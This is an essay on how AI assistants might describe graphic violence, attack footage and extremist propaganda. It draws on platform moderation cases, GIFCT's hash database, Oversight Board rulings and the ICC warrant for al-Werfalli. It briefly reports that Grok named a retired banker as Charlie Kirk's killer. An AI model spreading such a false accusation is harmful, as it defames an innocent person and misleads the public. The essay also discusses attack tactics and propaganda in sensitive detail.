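In September 2016 Facebook removed one of the best-known war photographs, Nick Ut's 1972 picture of a naked nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc, running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The picture broke Facebook's rule on child nudity. Facebook also deleted it from the Norwegian prime minister's page. After protests, it restored the picture because of its historical importance, a reason that would not have applied to a similar photo taken recently.

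An assistant could easily repeat that mistake if it treats any sentence containing "naked" and "child" as sexual. "A girl, badly burned and without clothes, runs down a road with other children" isn't sexual, and a model that refuses to write it can't teach anyone about the photograph. Developers should test their filters on this picture.

Reviewers can't apply an exception they don't know about. The Verge Today reports that Facebook misplaced its moderators' guidance on one exception for three years. The mistake came to light over a post about Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned Kurdish leader. Facebook couldn't say how many other posts it had wrongly removed in that time.

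Reviewers are more likely to make errors when they can't read a caption, because it often holds the context. After Facebook removed a post that mentioned the Taliban, the appeal went to a special queue where nobody reviewed it. According to The Verge Today, Facebook had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers on that queue. The captions on the Iranian videos were in Farsi, and a reviewer who couldn't read them would have seen only corpses. An assistant can translate a caption in seconds, but its developer should still check that it gives the same answer about the same clip when the caption is in English, Urdu or Farsi.

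Automated moderation also misclassifies warnings about violence as violence. TikTok (2025) said in August 2025 that automation made over 85% of its removals. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding false claims about war in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rule on violent and criminal behaviour and rejected Full Fact's appeal.

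Platforms also leave up posts they should remove. In *Image of gender based violence* (2024), the Oversight Board found that a post mocking a woman's serious injuries had stayed on Facebook for nearly two years. A user reported it three times, but no moderator looked at it because Meta automatically closed reports that nobody reviewed within 48 hours.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would automatically scan only for illegal and "high-severity" violations and wait for users to report the rest. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes. Its examples of high-severity violations didn't include graphic violence, so the effect on such footage is hard to judge. Wrongful removals continued, since the Mexican, Ukrainian, Brazilian and Iranian posts all came later.

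The following month, Instagram users found killings and mutilated bodies in Reels, the app's feed of recommended short videos, including some users who had set their content filter to the strictest level. Meta apologised for an error in its recommendations. Those users were harmed because Instagram chose the videos for them. An assistant would do the same if it ended an answer about a stabbing by suggesting similar clips.

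### Using the grading factors in an answer

YouTube designed its factors to decide what happens to an upload. Most are still useful to an assistant, but they should affect how it answers and only rarely whether it answers.

| Factor | What it should change in the answer |
|---|---|
| Focus on gore | Wounds take up only as much of the answer as the question requires |
| Duration | The assistant can give times so that people can skip the violence |
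| Blurring | The assistant mentions the blur and doesn't guess what is under it |
| Sensational title | The assistant ignores the tone and treats any facts in the title as claims |
| Signs of fiction | The assistant explains that the scene is staged and how it can tell |

Duration is the factor most likely to cause harm if a developer copies it directly. YouTube is more likely to keep a ten-minute video up if only six seconds of it are violent. A summariser that gave each event space in proportion to its length would mention those six seconds briefly or leave them out, even if somebody died. The summariser should choose what to mention by how serious each event is.

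Meta's list of injuries can help an assistant decide how much detail to give. "An explosion kills a man" is enough for most questions. The assistant can save "The explosion tears off his leg" for someone who asks, since Meta would remove a video showing that injury. The difference between still and moving images, which decided the Ukrainian case, doesn't matter in a written answer.

When a clip comes without context, the assistant can supply it. YouTube's list of basic facts is a good template: who is in the video, what happens, where and when it happens, and why the video exists.

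For the Mashhad video, an assistant might write: "The video shows several bodies in bags, some with severe injuries. The caption places it in a morgue in Mashhad and refers to January 9, 2026. Amnesty International has reported that security forces killed protesters during that crackdown. I haven't confirmed where this clip was filmed." With that text on the screen, the video would have a decent chance of getting an exception on YouTube.

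The Oversight Board thinks more advanced AI models may be better than current ones at recognising when someone shares graphic content to raise awareness, though it wants data and independent oversight before relying on them. The recent cases support this view, because a model that can read a Farsi caption and see that the bodies are in a morgue has most of the information Meta used when it reversed its decision.

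### When a claim about purpose should count

A platform can see the caption and the account behind a post, while an assistant often has only the user's word. Even on platforms, some accounts may claim to raise awareness in order to attract clicks and money, a concern the Oversight Board noted in the bus case.

Suppose a user says she is a forensic trainee and asks for details of a wound. Let p be the probability that she is telling the truth, B the benefit of the details to a real trainee, and H the harm they would do if she were lying. Answering does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(B + H).

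H includes only the harm that the answer adds. She already has the video, so if she is lying, she gains only a few unpleasant sentences. If H is a quarter of B, the assistant should answer as long as there is more than a 20% chance that she is telling the truth. Suppose instead that a man says he is a prisoner's brother and wants the assistant to work out from the background where the captors are holding him. If he is lying, the answer could get the prisoner killed. If H is 50 times B, the chance that he is telling the truth has to be above 98%, and no sentence in a chat can justify that much confidence. These numbers are invented, but the second request does require much more confidence than the first.

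The calculation also changes once people learn which claims work. If saying "I'm a journalist" gets a fuller description, people who collect videos of deaths will say it too, and p will fall. A developer should therefore imagine that everybody makes the claim. If the fuller description would still be acceptable, the assistant can give it to anyone who asks. If not, the developer needs a check outside the conversation, such as verified accounts for newsrooms or investigators.

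An unverified claim can still help the assistant decide where to start. The assistant can also believe someone who asks for less detail. A man who says the victim was his friend and he doesn't want the details does no harm if he made it up.

How people talk about the victim is also evidence, but easy to misread. YouTube counts a shocked emoji against an uploader, yet someone who has just watched a stranger die might well send one to an assistant. Meta's test, whether the person takes pleasure in the suffering, is better. If a user writes "lol, what happened to this idiot", the assistant can answer that a lorry hit the man and he appears to be dead. It should answer without joking, and decline if the user then asks for a funnier version.

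## Attack footage and extremist propaganda

On March 15, 2019, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. According to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 before Facebook took it down. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

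In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others that were already up, so it stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone on Facebook could see them. The figure of 4,000 views covers only the original, and the number of views for the 300,000 removed copies is unknown. If each had ten, the total would be three million views.

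Facebook had made a fingerprint of the original and compared new uploads with it. But people were sharing more than 800 visibly different versions, and some no longer looked enough like the original to match. Some people altered copies to get them past the filter, but many others unintentionally shared altered copies, such as recordings of a screen or clips that a website had re-edited. Facebook began matching soundtracks as well, to find copies whose images had changed too much. According to Rosen, official ISIS propaganda doesn't spread this way, because mainstream media don't rebroadcast it and few people outside a core of followers share it.

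Facebook's classifiers missed the livestream too. They needed thousands of examples to learn from, and few such videos existed. Facebook also worried that a more sensitive classifier would flag thousands of streams of shooting games, making the real attack hard to find among them.

Some people shared the video because they admired the killer, others because they were curious or wanted to condemn him. Facebook banned every copy, including short clips in news reports.

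### The shared database

Two months after the attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary promises by governments and companies to act against terrorist and violent extremist content online. Much of the practical work fell to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017.

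GIFCT runs a database of fingerprints that its member companies share. At first it covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added footage by attackers who film their own violence, and later manifestos. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million fingerprints of 408,000 distinct items, including 79,000 videos, by the end of 2025. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal isn't automatic.

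GIFCT also set up an emergency procedure modelled on the response to Christchurch. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists four conditions for activating it: the attack is real, the attacker or an accomplice recorded it, the recording shows a murder or attempted murder, and the recording is spreading on members' platforms or seems bound to. GIFCT first activated the protocol in October 2019, after a gunman livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced it with three kinds of alert, one of them for content made by attackers.

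This kind of alert has become much more common. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists ten between January and November 10, 2026. In all of 2025, GIFCT activated this alert or the older protocol only twice. The new definitions may explain part of the increase.

It is harder to say how well the system works. Two teenagers killed three men at the Islamic Center of San Diego on May 18, 2026. GIFCT (2026) activated its alert the next morning and ended it about 46 hours later, by which time members had added roughly 110 distinct items to the database. The database holds 46,280 fingerprints for the 2022 attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 90,772 for Christchurch. These figures measure how much companies catalogued, and a high number could mean that they worked thoroughly or that the video had already spread widely. The New York Times reported that one copy of the Buffalo video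 had more than three million views on Streamable, a site that didn't join GIFCT until 2024.

A single viewer can also keep livestreamed footage available after the platform ends the stream, by recording it. The Associated Press article *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting* (2026) reports that prosecutors in North Carolina charged a 17-year-old girl with murder by aiding and abetting. They accuse her of recording the San Diego stream and spreading the attackers' writings.

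### Should an assistant check the database?

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, the same year X left to focus on its own safety work. Only members can use GIFCT's database, so X, where people publicly ask Grok about attack videos, no longer has access. Anthropic isn't on GIFCT's list of companies that use the database or are connecting to it. Most companies on that list host content posted by their users.

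An assistant that accepts video should check uploads against the database if GIFCT's terms allow it, but it shouldn't block every match the way it would with child sexual abuse material. Most of the fingerprints are labeled by type of content, and about three-quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorism. Whether a clip does that can depend on how someone presents it. Other members have given feedback on only about 2% of the fingerprints, so it's possible that no one outside the company that submitted an item has checked it.

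A match is more useful as information for the model. With the label "Christchurch", the assistant can identify the attack without guessing from the images, and can treat the attacker's statements with caution. However, only about 13% of the fingerprints name an attack, and the database is weakest in the first hours after one. The database probably wouldn't have prevented Grok's mistakes about Charlie Kirk's killing or Bondi Beach, because bystanders filmed those clips and GIFCT's emergency sharing covers footage made by attackers.

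### The European Union's one-hour rule

European Union law requires hosting companies to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from an authority in any member state. The rule, Regulation 2021/784, has applied since June 2022. If a company has never received such an order before, the authority must normally explain the procedure 12 hours before issuing it. Companies that persistently fail to comply risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

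The regulation defines terrorist content as material that incites terrorism (including by glorifying it), recruits for it, gives instructions for it or threatens it. It exempts material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to counter terrorism. The authority has to assess the true purpose, so calling a propaganda video a documentary doesn't exempt it. A genuine documentary is exempt, but a company with an hour to act will probably remove it first and consider objections afterwards.

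The regulation applies to companies that store content for users and make it available to the public. It might cover Grok's replies on X, but it probably doesn't cover answers in a private chat. Its definition of terrorist content is still a good guide for any assistant. A sober account of a massacre doesn't incite, recruit, instruct or threaten, but a polished version of the killer's speech could do all four.

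### Bystander footage from Moscow

On March 22, 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue in Moscow. Meta designated this a terrorist attack the same day, which triggered a ban on the attackers' own footage and on bystanders' images of visible victims under attack. Meta had applied the same ban to the October 7 hostage video.

Two Facebook users posted a video apparently filmed by a bystander. One added prayers for the victims, and the other wrote that there was no place for terrorism. Meta had already added the video to its matching system, so it removed both posts within minutes. A third user posted a still image of the gunmen and victims, and noted that Ukraine had denied involvement. Meta's system didn't detect the image. A moderator removed it the next day, after about 6,000 views, and Meta blocked the user from posting for 30 days.

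In the Oversight Board's *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024), the majority ordered Meta to restore all three posts with warning screens. The posts broke Meta's rule, but they condemned the attack or informed people about it, and the victims were hard to identify. Tens of millions of Russians had already watched the footage, many on state-run channels, while their president claimed Ukraine was linked to the attack. In a survey a month later, half of the respondents believed Ukrainian intelligence was involved. One of the posts Meta removed had reported Ukraine's denial, and removing it did nothing to correct that belief.

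The minority wanted the posts to stay down out of respect for the dead and their families. It argued that people could have discussed the attack, or challenged the government's story, without showing the most graphic moments.

A written answer avoids most of this disagreement because it gives people the information the majority wanted them to have without showing the images that troubled the minority. An assistant can say, "Gunmen shoot at people inside a shopping and concert complex, and several fall. An affiliate of the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Ukraine has denied any involvement."

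Meta hasn't adopted the Board's recommendation to allow such footage with a warning screen. In *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024), Meta said it was still assessing whether the change was feasible and expected to give more detail in 2026. Meanwhile, under a revised approach, it removes all such imagery for a set period after an attack, without penalising the people who post it. It later removes only posts that glorify or support the attack.

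### The attacker's message

Meta said it banned the footage partly to protect the victims' dignity. It also said that quickly removing the footage disrupts the attacker's propaganda and lowers the risk that someone will imitate the attack, two reasons the Centre for Law and Democracy (2024) quoted in its submission on the Moscow case.

The propaganda argument is strong when the attacker made the video. The San Diego attackers wanted sympathisers to spread their footage, according to *San Diego Mosque Shooters' Apparent Manifestos Reveal Anti-Muslim Extremism*, an analysis by the ADL, an American group that tracks antisemitism and extremism. They also asked for their writings and fan-style edits of mass killers to circulate. Someone who reposts the full video therefore helps carry out the attackers' plan, even if the caption condemns them.

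The argument is weaker for bystander footage. The Oversight Board said that film from a security camera or a frightened shopper is less likely to make the violence look glamorous than film from a killer's head-mounted camera. Bystander footage can also turn people against the attackers. The World Jewish Congress objected that bystanders' and attackers' footage can be hard to tell apart, since many accomplices filmed and distributed footage of the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. An assistant that can't tell who filmed a clip should say so and treat any speech in it as cautiously as speech in the attacker's own video.

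### Does coverage inspire imitation?

The San Diego attackers named their manifesto after the Christchurch killer, cited dozens of white supremacist killers and quoted at least five of them. They said they hoped others would follow. The Associated Press's *The teens who attacked the Islamic Center of San Diego* (2026) called them the latest attackers to cite earlier atrocities.

Those manifestos are evidence that some attackers study and admire others, but they can't establish that footage or coverage caused the attack. People who write manifestos are choosing how the world will remember them, and it flatters them to claim a place among famous killers. The older attacker had also been active since 2022 on forums for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Nobody writes about the people who watched the Christchurch video and didn't go on to attack anyone.

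Statistical studies can cover many cases, but they disagree. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers et al., 2015) estimated that each American mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.3 more, with the added risk lasting about 13 days. *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (Lankford and Tomek, 2018) found no significant evidence of short-term contagion. Even if the first estimate is right, it applies to attacks close together in time, and the San Diego attack came seven years after Christchurch. Neither study measured who had watched a video, so they provide little evidence on whether footage is more dangerous than an ordinary news report.

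The criminologists Lankford and Madfis (2018) proposed in *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* that the media stop naming and showing attackers but keep reporting attacks in detail. The idea is plausible because some killers plainly want to be famous and their admirers treat them as heroes. But there is little direct evidence that leaving out a name prevents an attack, and such evidence would be hard to get because attacks are rare and the name almost always comes out somewhere.

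Weak evidence is enough to justify a precaution with little downside. Most people who ask what happens in an attack video don't need the killer's name, so the assistant can leave it out of a first answer. If they ask who did it, the assistant should tell them, provided the police or a court has named the person. It should also give the name without being asked when people are spreading a rumour that someone else did it. Grok named a retired banker as Kirk's killer, and he would have been much better off if Grok had given the real suspect's name once the police had released it.

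An assistant produces text, and the case for caution is stronger for text than for footage. Most of what the San Diego attackers quoted from their heroes was text, including passages from manifestos. A platform that removed all footage would have left that text in circulation.

### What a summary should keep and leave out

A careless description of an attack video can help the attacker by repeating their slogans, improving their argument, passing on their tactics or telling people where to find the original. AI video assistants need different rules for each of these risks.

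| Element of the video | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| The attack | State the place, the date, the number of dead and how it ended |
| The victims | Say who they were, using names only if families or reliable reports have published them |
| The ideology | Name it plainly and attribute it to the attacker |
| Slogans and symbols | Explain what they stand for, and give the exact words only if the user needs them |
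| Arguments | Paraphrase them briefly and add the facts against them |
| Tactics | Mention the general type of weapon, but no equipment lists, planning or assessment of what worked |
| Where the footage is | Give no links, site names, usernames or search terms |

For the San Diego video, an assistant could write: "Two teenagers filmed themselves attacking the Islamic Center of San Diego on May 18, 2026. They killed three men, including Amin Abdullah, a security guard who exchanged fire with them and started a lockdown that helped protect 140 children. The attackers then killed themselves. Their writings express white supremacist views and hatred of Muslims, Jews and many other groups."

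This answer contains more about the guard than about either attacker. He deserves the space, and his part is the most useful thing to know about the attack.

Arguments are the hardest part to summarise, because a good summary normally cuts repetition, puts the points in order and makes the reasoning easier to follow. The Associated Press described the San Diego writings as rambling, so summarising them this way would produce better propaganda than the attackers wrote. The assistant should keep its account short, attribute each claim to the attacker ("he claims"), and never supply a missing step or a stronger example.

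A summary should also include the contradictions. According to the ADL, the older San Diego attacker devoted a section to his hatred of Black people and also listed a Black school shooter among his heroes. Omitting that contradiction would make him sound more coherent than he was.

An assistant that rebuts a claim should address that specific claim. Suppose a speaker says that Jews are using immigration to wipe out white people. The assistant could say, "Immigration changes who lives in a country, but there is no evidence that anyone is directing it to eliminate white people." This is more useful than "This is hateful and false," which is true but won't persuade anyone who has started to wonder about the claim, and it is hardly longer. If the user then asks whether any of what the speaker says is true, the assistant should answer in more detail, because a refusal would leave the attacker's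 version as the only one the user has heard.

Whether an assistant should quote an extremist slogan depends on what the user needs. OpenAI's Model Spec accepts quotation with an explanation, which is about right. A father who has heard his son repeat an odd phrase from a video needs to know exactly what it means. Moderators also need the exact words, and GIFCT helps its members with translations of extremist slogans and slurs. In a general summary, the assistant need only write "he shouts a neo-Nazi slogan".

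When a user asks about the tactics in an attack, the assistant should consider whether the answer would help protect people or harm them. If the head of security at a mosque asks what protected people in San Diego, the assistant can discuss the guard and the lockdown. If someone asks what the attackers should have done differently, an accurate answer would be advice for the next attack, so the assistant should decline, even if the person says they work in security. They can ask how to protect a building instead.

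YouTube applies its violence policy to links in a video and even to a speaker telling viewers to visit another site. Assistants need a similar rule for their sources. Many add citations automatically, so an assistant could write a careful answer about an attack and then link to the page where it found the clip. Developers should keep sites that host such footage out of the citations and link to a news report or a court document instead. If someone finds a copy and wants it taken down, the assistant can explain how to report it without repeating the address.

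### Analysing propaganda and shortening it

An assistant should help a researcher who uploads an attacker's recorded manifesto and asks which earlier killers the attacker borrowed from, whom the recording was meant to recruit and how its argument changes halfway through. The assistant can compare passages, quote a few words where the wording matters and point out which claims are false. The result is an analysis of the manifesto that few of the attacker's admirers would want to share.

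Another user uploads the same recording and writes, "Cut this down to 200 words so people will actually read it." The assistant should decline and offer a short third-person account instead. Although this is also a request to summarize material the user supplied, the shortened version would be a new piece of propaganda in the attacker's voice, and more readable than the original.

Either user could claim to be a researcher, so the assistant should judge the text they want. One test is to imagine the answer posted without the conversation around it. If it would work as a recruitment post, the assistant shouldn't write it for anyone. The assistant can still answer a request for "the main points in five bullets" by writing "The speaker claims that..." and adding what is wrong with the claims. That would suit a teacher preparing a lesson, but not someone who wanted to spread the message.

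This test does hinder some real researchers. A linguist may need every word of the speech, including the slogans, but a complete transcript would work as propaganda if somebody posted it. For most extremist speeches, a line at the top identifying the speaker and the group is a reasonable safeguard. That line is not enough for a manifesto that an attacker recorded to accompany a killing, because anyone can delete it and the attacker was counting on people to spread the rest.

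For those recordings, the assistant can transcribe the passages a user asks about, with its comments between them, and the developer can reserve full transcripts for verified accounts. Researchers already work with similar restrictions. GIFCT describes READ, its collection of original extremist documents, as a restricted-access library. A student without a verified account would be limited to excerpts or have to ask a supervisor for access, but that is a smaller problem than an assistant producing clean copies of manifestos for anyone who uploads the video.

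## Footage as evidence of crimes

Footage that a platform has good reason to remove can also be the best evidence against the people in it. Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, was seeking asylum in Sweden when investigators came across a video of him and other fighters shooting bound prisoners in 2012. Sakhanh said that a court had sentenced the prisoners to death after a long trial. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) describes how the prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, disproved this. Attorps found YouTube videos of Sakhanh in the battle before the killings, obtained their exact upload times from YouTube and compared them with announcements the rebels had posted on Facebook. The killings took place within 48 hours of the announcement of the attack, which left no time for a long trial. Sakhanh received a life sentence.

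A moderator who watched those battle videos would have seen armed men fighting and had no reason to expect that a murder case would depend on the footage years later.

Context exceptions don't solve this problem, because they depend on why someone posted a clip. Juniper Downs, then YouTube's director of public policy, told The Intercept that a video of an attack can be news when a citizen journalist uploads it and glorification when another user does. The video is evidence in both cases, and a boastful post can make that evidence stronger. Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable* mentions a man who posed beside a corpse on a crucifix in Syria and put the photo on Facebook. A Dutch court convicted him of a war crime for both acts.

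### The Syrian videos

In the summer of 2017, YouTube began using new software to find extremist videos. Almost overnight, it shut down the channels of 900 groups and individuals documenting the war in Syria, according to The Intercept, along with a channel run by the investigative group Bellingcat. VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* quotes YouTube's announcement that more than 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month were taken down before anyone flagged them. This was useful for removing recruitment films, but some of the Syrian groups had collected extremist footage to serve as evidence, and the software treated their copies the same as anyone else's. YouTube said it was trying to improve its review process, according to IBTimes UK's *YouTube 'deleted war crime evidence in Syria'*.

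Some people had used the platforms as their backup. In January 2014 a Syrian named Abdulsalam photographed a bakery after a barrel bomb hit it, and uploaded the pictures to Facebook within hours because he didn't know how long his camera or computer would survive. Facebook removed them seven months later after users complained about the gore. By then the Islamic State had burned his office and the hard drive in it. Human Rights Watch had been investigating a pattern of attacks on bakeries in the same province, and its researcher said such photos could become important evidence at a trial.

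The Syrian Archive, a project of the nonprofit Mnemonic, downloads and catalogues videos before they disappear. It has helped restore more than 650,000 YouTube videos, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Human Rights Watch checked the social media links in its own publications, and its report includes the results along with Mnemonic's figures for June 2020.

| Collection | Items | No longer online | Share |
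|---|---|---|---|
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

Platforms didn't remove all of these, since users also delete their own posts or make them private. But the table covers only material that somebody had already saved or cited. YouTube said that about half of the videos it removed in early 2020 had no views, and no archive could have saved those.

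A video that has been online for years can disappear just when an investigator needs it. In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat found unusually clear footage of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen. It showed the bomb falling, dead children on the ground and enough of the landscape to work out the location. He sent the link to a colleague, who watched the video, but it was gone when Waters tried to watch it again the next day. He learned in 2020 that Mnemonic had a copy.

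### The warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli

In August 2017, the same summer as the Syrian removals, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant that relied heavily on execution videos from social media. The ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) accuses Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in Libya's Al-Saiqa Brigade, of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths in seven incidents. Each incident is on video, and Human Rights Watch says al-Werfalli's unit posted some of the videos. The judges also had witness interviews, internal orders and reports by other organisations, and at that stage they needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" the accusations.

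The warrant is a good model for describing a killing on film. In the fourth incident, two armed men approach two others, who are kneeling barefoot. Al-Werfalli sweeps his raised left hand down "in a manner that suggests" he is ordering the armed men to shoot, and they do. The wording separates the gesture visible in the video from the order the judges inferred.

Details that might look like padding matter legally. The victims kneel, many have their hands tied or behind their backs, and the two men in the fourth incident appear earlier in the same video in a cage. This indicates that they were prisoners. Killing a prisoner is a war crime, while killing an enemy in combat usually isn't. In several videos al-Werfalli wears a black T-shirt with the brigade's logo, which connects him to a unit. Investigators distinguish between lead evidence, which indicates that a crime took place, and linkage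 evidence, which connects someone to it. The description "Armed men kill several people" keeps only a little of the lead evidence and omits the linkage evidence entirely.

The warrant dates the killing in the first video "on or before" June 3, 2016, because the video was posted that day and an upload date gives only the latest possible day. In the seventh incident, Al-Werfalli reads from a document and says that it "shall be executed today 17/07/2017". An investigator needs his exact words because they supply a date and suggest planning.

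The dead in the seventh video are easy to miscount. Gunmen shoot the prisoners row by row. When they shoot the first row of five, a man in the second row also falls, and a gunman pulls him back to his knees before the next round. A summariser that counted people falling would report one victim too many. According to the warrant, there were 18 victims in the rows and two more in a separate segment.

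Al-Werfalli never stood trial. Gunmen killed him in Benghazi in 2021, and the court later ended the case, so no defence lawyer challenged the videos.

### When the reason for removal isn't the footage

In October 2025 YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups: Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The deletions removed more than 700 videos, including investigations of killings and testimony from people who said Israeli forces had tortured them. Two of the groups said YouTube told them they had violated its guidelines, which could suggest that the videos were too graphic.

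YouTube confirmed to The Intercept (2025) that it had deleted the groups' accounts because of American sanctions, so blurring a wound or adding narration would have made no difference. The US government had imposed the sanctions over the groups' work with the International Criminal Court, and FIDH (2025), an international federation of human rights groups, reported them in September. Some of the videos survive on Facebook, Vimeo, the Internet Archive or other people's YouTube channels, but nobody has a complete list of what is missing.

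On November 23, 2026, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that the government may not punish Americans for giving evidence to the ICC. *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) reported that the order also covers sharing information with the three groups. The ruling restrains the government, so it doesn't by itself require YouTube to restore the channels, but it weakens the argument for keeping them down.

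If someone asks an assistant why an Al-Haq video is no longer available, it should cite the sanctions rather than guess that the video was too violent. If someone uploads a saved copy, the assistant can describe it like any other footage, because answering that person is hardly a service to Al-Haq.

In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions on the ICC as an institution, including a ban on transactions with it, according to *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). An American AI company might therefore decline to serve the court's own investigators, regardless of what its model is allowed to say about gore. In 2025, the court had already begun looking for service providers outside the United States.

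### Who keeps what a platform removes

Attorps, the Swedish prosecutor, told The Intercept that the removals worried him as a prosecutor but left him a bit relieved as a citizen, since such videos disturb people and can serve as propaganda. A platform can address both concerns by removing a video from public view and keeping a copy.

Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive for footage that may be evidence of crimes, run like a research library with restricted access. It pointed to the American system for child sexual abuse material, in which platforms preserve what they remove and send a copy to NCMEC. The comparison is useful, but the archive would have a harder job because its staff would have to decide which of millions of violent videos might matter to a court. A moderator can't know that from footage of a battle alone.

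American law is another obstacle. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies to hand over users' content without a warrant or other legal process. UN investigators, unlike American police, can't get a warrant, and the ICC has sometimes had to ask a member country's police to make the request. In 2020 Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide, asked a US court for posts by Myanmar officials that Facebook had taken down, and Facebook cited the act in opposing the request. Less than a month later, Facebook announced that it had given UN investigators some of the data it had preserved.

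To make a request, somebody also has to know that the post existed. One European investigator told Human Rights Watch that a removed post almost always leaves a trace, because other people mention it. A video that a filter blocks at upload leaves no such trace.

Lawmakers have done a little about this since 2020. The EU regulation behind the one-hour removal rule also requires companies to keep terrorist content for six months after removing it. That helps police investigate a recent attack, but it helps less with war crimes, for which Alexa Koenig of Berkeley's Human Rights Center told The Intercept to expect a timeline of at least five years. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU passed Regulation 2022/838, which allows its judicial agency, Eurojust, to store evidence of war crimes but doesn't require platforms to send it anything.

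Platforms have mostly had to be asked to preserve evidence, separately for each war. In Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Groups Call on Social Media Platforms to Preserve Evidence* (2021), several groups, including Mnemonic, urged platforms to save material from Afghanistan. In the case of the Armenian prisoners, the Oversight Board told Meta to develop a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with the authorities where appropriate.

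An AI assistant is a poor place to keep evidence, because people delete their chats and developers delete old files. If a user uploads what looks like a record of a serious crime, the assistant should suggest once that they keep the original and consider offering a copy to an archive such as Mnemonic.

### What the Berkeley Protocol requires

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and Koenig's centre wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide for people who investigate crimes with material from the internet. It warns that graphic content can be strong evidence and is also among the content most likely to disappear. Investigators should therefore save it early, before they have finished checking whether it is genuine.

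For use in court, investigators should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. The protocol also recommends saving the video file, its metadata, relevant comments and a record of who collected everything and when. They then compute an ordinary hash of the file, not a perceptual one, so that even a tiny alteration will show.

Preservation means storing an untouched original and working only on copies. Experts recommend at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different place. The chain of custody is a log of everyone who has held the file, when they passed it on and what they did with it. If a defence lawyer suggests that someone trimmed the video, the prosecution can produce the log and recompute the hash.

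None of this shows that the video was genuine to begin with, because a fake video can have a hash too. To check whether it is genuine, investigators verify the source, the file and the content, and compare the results. They look at what else the uploader has posted and whether that person seems to have been in the country. They check the metadata, although platforms often strip or replace it. They match hills and buildings to satellite images to find the location, and use the length of shadows to estimate the time of day.

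An assistant can help analyze a video's content by listing details such as shop signs, a minaret or the direction of shadows, translating what people shout, and suggesting which details someone could check. It should not try to identify people by their faces, since the protocol advises that this usually takes a trained forensic expert.

The protocol also requires that someone be able to explain any automated tool in court. With a large language model, an investigator can state which version they used, what they asked and which frames it received, but they can't really explain why it wrote "falls" and not "jumps". A person should therefore use the model's description to find where to look in the footage, then testify about what they saw themselves.

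### Describing a crime on film

A court wouldn't rely on an AI assistant's summary of footage, whether vague or specific, but a vague summary does damage well before a trial because people search archives by text. If the assistant summarizes a video of a bound prisoner being shot from behind as "A man is hurt", which would also describe a cyclist with a grazed knee, an investigator who searches for "hands tied" won't find it.

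| Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| A man is hurt. | At 0:42 a gun fires behind a man with bound hands, and he falls forward. |
| An officer orders an execution. | A man in uniform lowers his arm, and two others shoot a second later. The gesture may be a signal. |
| This is a war crime. | The man is kneeling with his hands tied, and I see no weapon near him. |
| This happened in Aleppo in 2014. | The caption says Aleppo, January 2014. I haven't confirmed either. |
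| Nobody else is hurt. | I see nobody else hurt, but the camera points at the ground from 0:50 to 1:05. |

A timestamp gives the position in the file, not the time of day. Somebody may have cut ten seconds from the start of another copy, which would change the timestamp of the same event, so the assistant should name the file it used. The assistant also can't time an event more precisely than the interval between its frames. If the software took one image every ten seconds, the assistant should write "between 0:40 and 0:50".

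A description of footage can include inferences if it keeps them separate from observations. The judges in the al-Werfalli case recorded both a gesture and their inference that it was an order. A reader told only about the gesture might have missed its significance. Because the judges wrote down both, a defence lawyer could accept that the gesture was made but dispute that it was an order.

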